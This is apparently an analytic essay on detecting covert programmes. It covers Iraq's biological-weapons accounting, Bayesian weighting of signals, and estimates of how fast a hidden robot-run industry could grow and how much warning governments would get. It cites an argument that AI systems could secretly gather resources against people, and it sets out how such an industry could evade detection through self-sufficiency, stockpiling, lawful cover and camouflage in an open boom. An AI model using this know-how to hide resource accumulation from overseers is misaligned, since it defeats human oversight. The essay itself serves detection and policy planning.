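Evidence on growth medium only partly explains why Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 to making biological agents for an offensive programme. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, a section of a US Senate report, quotes the October 2002 estimate as crediting that evidence for the confession, but Iraq was also hoping for an end to sanctions and had tied its cooperation to that. Iraq denied putting the agents into weapons until 17 August, ten days after the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. It then declared 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

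Comparing imports with hospital needs exposed a false story but was a poor way to measure the programme. The inspectors suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for production and medium use in July to explain the missing 17 tonnes. In its final accounting, the United Nations (1999) said it could not balance the biological accounts because neither side had a firm basis.

The unexplained growth medium then contributed to the next false alarm. The October 2002 estimate said Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it had declared, and that it still had biological weapons. The Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, and probably the remaining agent, in 1991 and 1992. Analysts had taken the gap in the accounts as a sign that the weapons still existed, when it showed only that Iraq had not explained what happened to some of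 the medium.

### Combining several signals

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives a way to combine evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a signal = odds before × (chance of the signal with a programme / chance without one)

Suppose one company in 1,000 hides a programme, and a signal appears in 40 per cent of companies that do and 2 per cent of those that don't. Companies with a hidden programme are then 20 times as likely to show the signal. Finding it in a company raises the odds of a hidden programme from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2 per cent. A second independent signal of the same strength raises the odds to 400:999, a probability of about 29 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 companies.

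| | Hidden programmes | Innocent companies | Share hiding a programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All companies | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| First signal | 40 | 1,998 | 2% |
| Both signals | 16 | 40 | 29% |

A third such signal would raise the share to 89 per cent. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, both among companies with programmes and among innocent ones. They may not be, for two common reasons.

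Several reports may come from one source. In 2001 and 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports on a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. All three turned out to rest on the same forged documents, so the second and third added no evidence. If a source invents a programme 5 per cent of the time when there is none, its report can raise the odds that a programme exists by at most a factor of 20, even if it always reports real programmes. Thirty reports from that source raise the odds no further if they could all be part of one invention.

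The signals may also share an innocent cause. The October 2002 estimate cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools as support for its case on the tubes. A country with a large rocket and missile industry might want all of these, and two sources had linked the magnets to missiles. Suppose that, among companies showing the first signal, half of the innocent ones and 60 per cent of those with a programme also show the second. The second signal multiplies the odds by only 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and the probability rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent instead of 29.

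Evidence against a programme works the same way. Suppose an analyst put the odds that the tubes were for centrifuges at 10 to 1. Suppose also that a rocket maker was certain to order tubes with the exact dimensions of Iraq's rocket, while a centrifuge designer had a 1 in 20 chance of doing so, perhaps as a disguise. The odds fall to 1 to 2. If no purchases of bearings and casings for a centrifuge plant were seen, and there was a 1 in 5 chance that real ones would escape notice, the odds fall to 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but to stay confident, an analyst who had written down similar numbers in 2002 would have had to explain why the rocket's dimensions did not matter.

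Iraq's statement that the aluminium tubes were for rockets should have changed the odds of a centrifuge programme very little, since Iraq would have said so either way. Some American analysts took it as a cover story that supported the centrifuge theory, but a denial can't support that theory if a confession would have supported it too.

A lack of signals is usually weak evidence that no programme exists. If a programme has only a 40 per cent chance of producing a signal and innocent companies produce it 2 per cent of the time, seeing nothing multiplies the odds of a programme by 0.6 / 0.98 = 0.61. An analyst who began with a probability of 50 per cent would still be at 38 per cent. For the calutrons, the lack of signals was even weaker evidence, because analysts were looking mainly for purchases that a calutron programme did not need to make.

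### A robotics firm that breaks no law

Many of these checks are designed to catch lies or broken rules, but a robotics firm that was quietly building a machine industry might buy everything lawfully, under its own name and for its true purpose of making robots. The analyst would then need to find out whether the firm sold its robots or kept them to build more factories.

Suppose the firm buys 600,000 speed reducers in a year, twice as many as the year before, orders a large transformer and doubles its electricity use. Rapid growth explains all three changes, so they are not independent signals. If the analyst compared the firm with robot makers that were not growing, each change might seem three times as likely under a hidden programme, and together they would multiply the odds by 27. The right comparison for the transformer and the electricity use is with other firms whose orders have also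 doubled.

Here the analyst can do the equivalent of the growth-medium check by counting robots. The reducers are enough for 100,000 robots, or perhaps 90,000 after allowing for spares and scrap. If customers' records and export statistics show 30,000 robots and warehouses hold another 10,000, then 50,000 are unaccounted for. The probabilities in the next table are guesses, and each assumes that the analyst has already seen the signals in the rows above it.

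| Signal | Chance if the firm keeps its robots to expand | Chance if it is an ordinary firm | Ratio | Probability so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducer orders double | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Large transformer on order | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.4% |
| Electricity use doubles | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.4% |
| More than half of its robots missing | 80% | 2% | 40 | 15% |

The suspicion rests almost entirely on the robot count, and even with that evidence there is an 85 per cent chance that the firm is ordinary. It may rent its robots out, run warehouses for other companies or be building up stock for a launch. Each explanation can be checked, because rented robots have paying users, warehouses have clients, and stock should be in a building somewhere. A refusal to answer would be weak evidence, because most firms don't discuss their customers.

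The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1 in 1,000. There is no good data for this figure because nobody has yet found a hidden machine industry. With the same four signals, a starting figure of 1 in 10,000 gives under 2 per cent, and 1 in 100 gives 63 per cent. Two analysts could therefore agree on how to interpret every purchase and still disagree about whether to investigate. The robot count would be worth doing whichever figure they start from, because it costs less than an inspection and could change both their minds.

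## Estimating the warning time for a growing machine industry

The time an analyst has to count a firm's missing robots depends on how fast the firm's factories can build more factories. Nobody has measured this speed, because no industry has ever grown without human workers. Published estimates of how quickly the machines could multiply assume AI that can do any job a human can, including controlling robots.

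### The case for fast growth

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages of industrial growth. At first AI directs human workers. Better workers might double physical output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again, a combined gain they round to tenfold. Then robots replace the workers, including those who build robots, and the number of robots doubles about once a year. Finally, very small machines take over, and their number could double in days or weeks because small things are quicker to build.

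The one-year figure comes from two rough calculations. The better one compares what factories make with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints billions, an obvious slip.) If all that value had been new factories, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. They ignore the fact that new factories can start building others before the two years are up. Allowing for that gives

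ln 2 × 5.4 / 2.6 = 1.4 years

before any help from AI.

The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that worked day and night might do $240,000 of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories, and building new ones in a hurry costs far more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the paid engineers. They call the note rough, and its estimates are not quite consistent. They give about a year for the first doublings in the main text but end the appendix with "a few years".

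Manufacturing figures leave out the mines and power stations that factories depend on. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes them by using American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He calculates how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made into more machines, using the production methods of 2017. After allowing for robots, costlier mining and construction delays, the doubling time is 1.2 years if factories run in shifts around the clock and nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, these become 2.2 and 1.2 years. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that gives the details, shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by removing offices and other things that only human workers need, closing the gap between average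 and good factories, and reviving older methods that used more labour and less machinery.

Forethought's estimate agrees with Binder's, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar, who made Forethought's estimate, thank Binder for helping to suggest their better method.

Construction time limits how far anyone can push these numbers. Suppose each dollar of machinery makes a dollars of new machinery a year, and a new machine starts work L years after its materials are committed. An industry that doubles every T years then needs

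a = (ln 2 / T) × 2^(L/T)

The last factor is how much the industry grows while the materials wait. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the average wait at two to three months if robots can finish a factory in three to six months. The next table uses three months.

| Doubling time | Output needed per dollar of machinery each year |
| --- | --- |
| One year | $0.82 |
| Six months | $1.96 |
| One month | $67 |

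American manufacturers produced about $0.48 of value added per dollar of fixed capital in 2022. If machines take three months to build, doubling the industry in a year requires less than twice that productivity, and doubling it in six months requires about four times. Doubling it in one month would require about 140 times, so it would only be feasible with machines that can be built in days.

There is some precedent for a doubling time of six months. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, found that American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War and fighter output 2.8-fold, which correspond to doubling times of five and a half and eight months. But the tank factories took their steel, tools and workers from the rest of the economy, and a hidden industry that did the same would leave records throughout the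 economy.

Davidson and Hadshar rely on biology and experience curves for doubling times of days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Experience curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry produces more, suggest that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Davidson and Hadshar extend these curves over a billionfold increase in robots, far beyond any data, so a one-month doubling time is best treated as an extreme case.

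None of these estimates assumes the growth is secret. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a large population of AI systems with roughly human abilities could gather money, property and computing power without people noticing, or at least without their grasping the scale. He assumes the systems would cooperate against people, and leaves the reasons for another essay. He guesses there would be some warning signs but doubts people would act on them in time. He doesn't estimate how much such systems would have to buy, which an analyst needs to know.

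### The case that suppliers would notice or stop it

The main objection is that a few firms control goods that any advanced industry needs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden computing sites become impossible to find as they shrink, but that controlling the supply of new chips stays feasible for longer. If the controls work, governments need to find the hidden sites only once, because no new chips can reach them afterwards.

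That would be a serious obstacle for a growing industry. Suppose an industry started with the million or so AI chips that nobody can account for and put one in each robot. If it made 100,000 robots in its first year and doubled its output each year after that, it would run out of chips during the fourth year.

In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter suggested that advanced chips might hold back even an open industrial boom, though only after several doublings. The reply was that chip factories are a small part of the machinery such an economy needs, so it could build more of them to make up for long delays. That is plausible for a whole economy but much less so for a secret one, which can't buy lithography machines unnoticed. Another commenter weakened the objection by distinguishing the most advanced chips from older kinds, whose production would be much easier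 to expand. The objection is therefore strong only if the robots need advanced chips.

Speed reducers are a weaker barrier. Denain and Rivière find that reducers are the only common robot part in short supply, and that world output could support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. But making reducers requires no clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly jumped. They count about 17 million precision reducers a year across three types, far more than the 3 million used for the watch list. On their count, the hypothetical complex's 600,000 reducers would be 3.5 per cent of world output instead of 20. That is less than the normal yearly variation of 5 per cent, so an analyst could not rely on production figures and would have to find the order with a supplier.

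### What a growing industry has to buy

A machine industry's purchases depend on its closure, the share of its inputs by mass that it makes for itself. Engineers have studied closure mostly for factories in space, where imports must be launched by rocket. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) says nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, because making chips takes heavy equipment that would use up much of the industry's resources. But with nearly full closure, imports grow as fast as the industry does, and on Earth those imports could reveal a hidden industry.

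*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) defines doubling as doubling the factory's mass, its energy production and its output of machines, without requiring an exact copy. If the mass M doubles every T years, it grows at a rate of M × ln 2 / T. If the industry makes a share c of its inputs itself, then

yearly purchases = (1 − c) × M × ln 2 / T

An industry of 10,000 tonnes, about the weight of the Eiffel Tower, that doubles every six months takes in 10,000 × 0.693 / 0.5, or about 13,900 tonnes a year. With 95 per cent closure, it buys about 690 tonnes a year. Both rates apply at that moment and quadruple over the following year. The comparison with world output uses the same round figures as the price estimates. The steel column treats the whole purchase as steel, and the copper column assumes that copper is 3 per cent of it, as in the hypothetical robots.

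| Share of inputs bought | Tonnes a year | Share of world steel | Share of world copper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 13,900 | 7 parts per million | 15 parts per million |
| 5 per cent | 690 | 0.4 parts per million | 0.8 parts per million |

An analyst could not find either industry in world metal figures. An industry would have to take 12 per cent of the world's copper to cause an unusual price rise. One that bought everything would reach that share at about 78 million tonnes, and one with 95 per cent closure would reach it at about 1.6 billion tonnes.

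The formula leaves out replacements for worn-out machines and metal lost in manufacturing. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, purchases would be about 7 per cent higher with a six-month doubling time and 14 per cent higher with a one-year doubling time. Metal losses could matter more, since a machinist may cut away half of a block, but the industry could melt and reuse the scrap.

The industry also has to start from something. The 2021 space paper calls this the seed mass, the smallest factory that can make every part and machine it needs for growth. If the industry buys a seed of S tonnes, then by the time it reaches M tonnes it has bought, in total,

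S + (1 − c) × (M − S)

With a seed of 1,000 tonnes and 95 per cent closure, an industry that has grown to 10,000 tonnes has bought 1,450 tonnes, about two-thirds of it before growth began. Its purchases after the seed would not total 1,000 tonnes until it reached 21,000 tonnes. The seed purchases are therefore probably the best chance to detect a high-closure industry through what it buys. They would include gear-grinding machines, machine-tool controls and other goods from the watch list.

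The chance that at least one supplier reports an industry by the time it reaches a given size does not depend on its doubling time, because a fast industry buys as much and sends as many enquiries as a slow one to reach that size. If the industry sent one enquiry for every five tonnes, and suppliers reported 1 per cent of enquiries, the chance of at least one report by 10,000 tonnes would be over 99.9 per cent, whether the growth took ten years or one. Faster growth would, however, leave less time after the report.

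### From detection to the point of no return

Suppose an industry becomes too big to stop when it reaches size D, and analysts detect it at size s. It has to double log₂(D/s) times in between. If people need a time A to confirm the suspicion, agree on a response and carry it out, then

warning time = T × log₂(D/s) − A

Choosing D is difficult. Here D is the size at which the industry uses as much metal and parts each year as the whole world does today, assuming for now that it buys everything it uses. A price signal that appears when the industry's purchases reach 12 per cent of world demand then leaves about three doublings before D. A trace found at one ten-thousandth of world demand, such as a suspicious order for about 1,700 reducers, leaves about 13.

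For A, the table uses the three and a half years that Britain and the United States took to act against the Khan network.

| Doubling time | Price signal: time to point of no return | After the Khan delay | Early trace: time to point of no return | After the Khan delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 3.1 years | 5 months too late | 13.3 years | 9.8 years left |
| Six months | 1.5 years | 2 years too late | 6.6 years | 3.1 years left |
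| One month | 3 months | 3.2 years too late | 13 months | 2.4 years too late |

The price signal comes too late in every row, though only narrowly when the doubling time is one year. An early trace gives enough warning for the two slower industries but is useless for the fastest.

The Khan delay is a harsh standard, because the two governments chose to wait and learn more. The South African police took nine months from the American request to the raid on Tradefin, without much hurry. With a nine-month response, the price signal would leave more than two years if the industry doubled every year and nine months if it doubled every six months. Even if it doubled every month, an early trace would leave about four months. Governments that wanted more time could therefore agree in advance on what evidence would justify an inspection, which would shorten A without better data.

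But A also includes the wait for records. During a ten-month wait for a trade table, an industry that doubles every month would grow about a thousandfold.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share of world demand that analysts must be able to detect:

s = D × 2^(−A/T)

With the Khan delay, analysts would have to notice the industry when its purchases were about 9 per cent of world demand if it doubled every year, or 0.8 per cent if it doubled every six months. If it doubled every month, they would have to notice purchases of six grams of copper a year. No system of records could do that, so governments would have to control the chips or the lithography machines beforehand to stop an industry growing that fast.

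The formula also treats a trace as conclusive. In the earlier example of the robotics firm, four signals together raised the probability of a hidden machine industry only to 15 per cent. A government would be unlikely to close a factory on that evidence, and A includes the time it takes to count the robots or inspect the site.

### What hiding costs in speed

The most direct way for an industry to leave less of a trace is **closure**, which means making its own inputs instead of buying them. If an industry makes a share c of its inputs, then when its purchases reach any given level it is 1 / (1 − c) times as large as an industry that buys them all, so analysts lose log₂(1 / (1 − c)) doublings of warning. At 95 per cent closure they lose 4.3 doublings. The price signal then appears only after the point of no return, and an early trace gives nine doublings of warning instead of 13.

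But an industry that makes more of its own inputs needs more kinds of machine. A small factory might use its bearing line for only a few hours a week, and idle machinery slows growth. Binder's one-year doubling time is for a whole economy with hundreds of industries, all producing on a large scale, so a small industry with the same closure would probably grow more slowly. If reaching 95 per cent closure lengthens the doubling time by more than about half, an early trace gives more warning than it would for the less self-sufficient industry. High closure therefore hides an industry much better from price signals than from suppliers' reports.

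Lawful cover makes each purchase look ordinary. A robotics firm that sells some of its robots has a good reason to buy reducers, but selling robots slows its growth because those robots cannot build its own factories. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months instead of about every year. The firm's customers would also have records that make its robots easier to count.

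**Stockpiles** let an industry keep growing after its purchases stop. At Bitterfeld, the calcium purchases ended before the Soviet bomb test, and a hidden industry might likewise buy years of parts in advance. An industry of 10,000 tonnes with 95 per cent closure would need 3,500 tonnes of bought parts to double three more times. If those parts cost as much per tonne as the machines it makes, paying for them out of its own output would delay it by about two-fifths of a doubling. The parts it can't make are mostly chips and precision components, which cost far more per tonne, so the real delay would be longer. Stockpiling also moves purchases to a time when the industry is smaller, so if suppliers report the orders, the warning comes up to three doublings earlier.

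An industry that grows inside one country leaves no customs records, but outside China it would usually have to wait for new domestic suppliers. Even in China it would lack the best lithography machines, and Huawei's difficulties suggest this could delay it by years.

The national government could still see a private firm's growth in company registers, electricity use and tax returns. If the government itself owned the industry, foreign analysts would probably learn of it from human sources, satellite images or the government's own announcements. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in this kind of growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a country that waived building permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. Such growth would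 be hard to keep secret, and other countries would have to decide openly how to respond.

An open boom elsewhere would hide a secret industry without the industry spending anything on concealment. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and other physical goods in the early years, which would make demand for the watched goods much more erratic. If the usual variation v in the ratio q/(vQ) rose from 5 to 50 per cent, a hidden buyer could be ten times larger before it stood out in the statistics, which would shorten the warning by another 3.3 doublings. Suppliers struggling to fill orders would also have less reason to ask questions about a new customer.

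### Which assumptions decide the result

The next table starts from the most favourable row of the warning table, which assumes a one-year doubling time, an early trace and the Khan delay, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Warning time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.8 years |
| Response takes nine months | 12.5 years |
| Trace appears at one-thousandth of world demand | 6.5 years |
| Industry has 95 per cent closure | 5.5 years |
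| Doubling time is six months | 3.1 years |
| Point of no return is at 1 per cent of world demand | 3.1 years |
| Each doubling takes a fifth less time than the last | 1.1 years |

The last change, which uses the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range, matters most. It assumes that the growth rate doubles each time the industry has doubled three times. Any number of doublings then takes less than five years in total, so detecting the industry earlier adds little warning time. The assumption is probably too pessimistic for a small hidden industry, because experience curves describe learning across a whole sector. Ten hidden doublings from a few hundred robots would add little to the experience of the world's open robot makers. If the open makers were learning quickly, though, a hidden industry could copy them.

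The point of no return is the assumption with the least evidence. An industry might be able to defend itself, or make itself too costly to shut down, long before it used as much metal as the whole world. Davidson and Hadshar say that a fast industrial explosion could give one country a decisive military advantage, but they do not say how large its industry would have to be. If the point of no return comes at 1 per cent of world demand and the industry has 95 per cent closure, an early trace comes more than a year too late, even with a one-year doubling time.

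Expressing the threshold as a share of today's demand also assumes that the rest of the world economy doesn't grow. If the open economy doubled every two years and the hidden industry doubled every year, its size relative to the economy would double only every two years, so analysts would have twice as long before it caught up. If hiding slowed the industry to a 20-month doubling time while open industries doubled every year, it would never catch up. After five years the open industries would have grown 32-fold and the hidden one eightfold. A secret machine industry is therefore most dangerous when other countries don't have the technology yet or have agreed not to use it.
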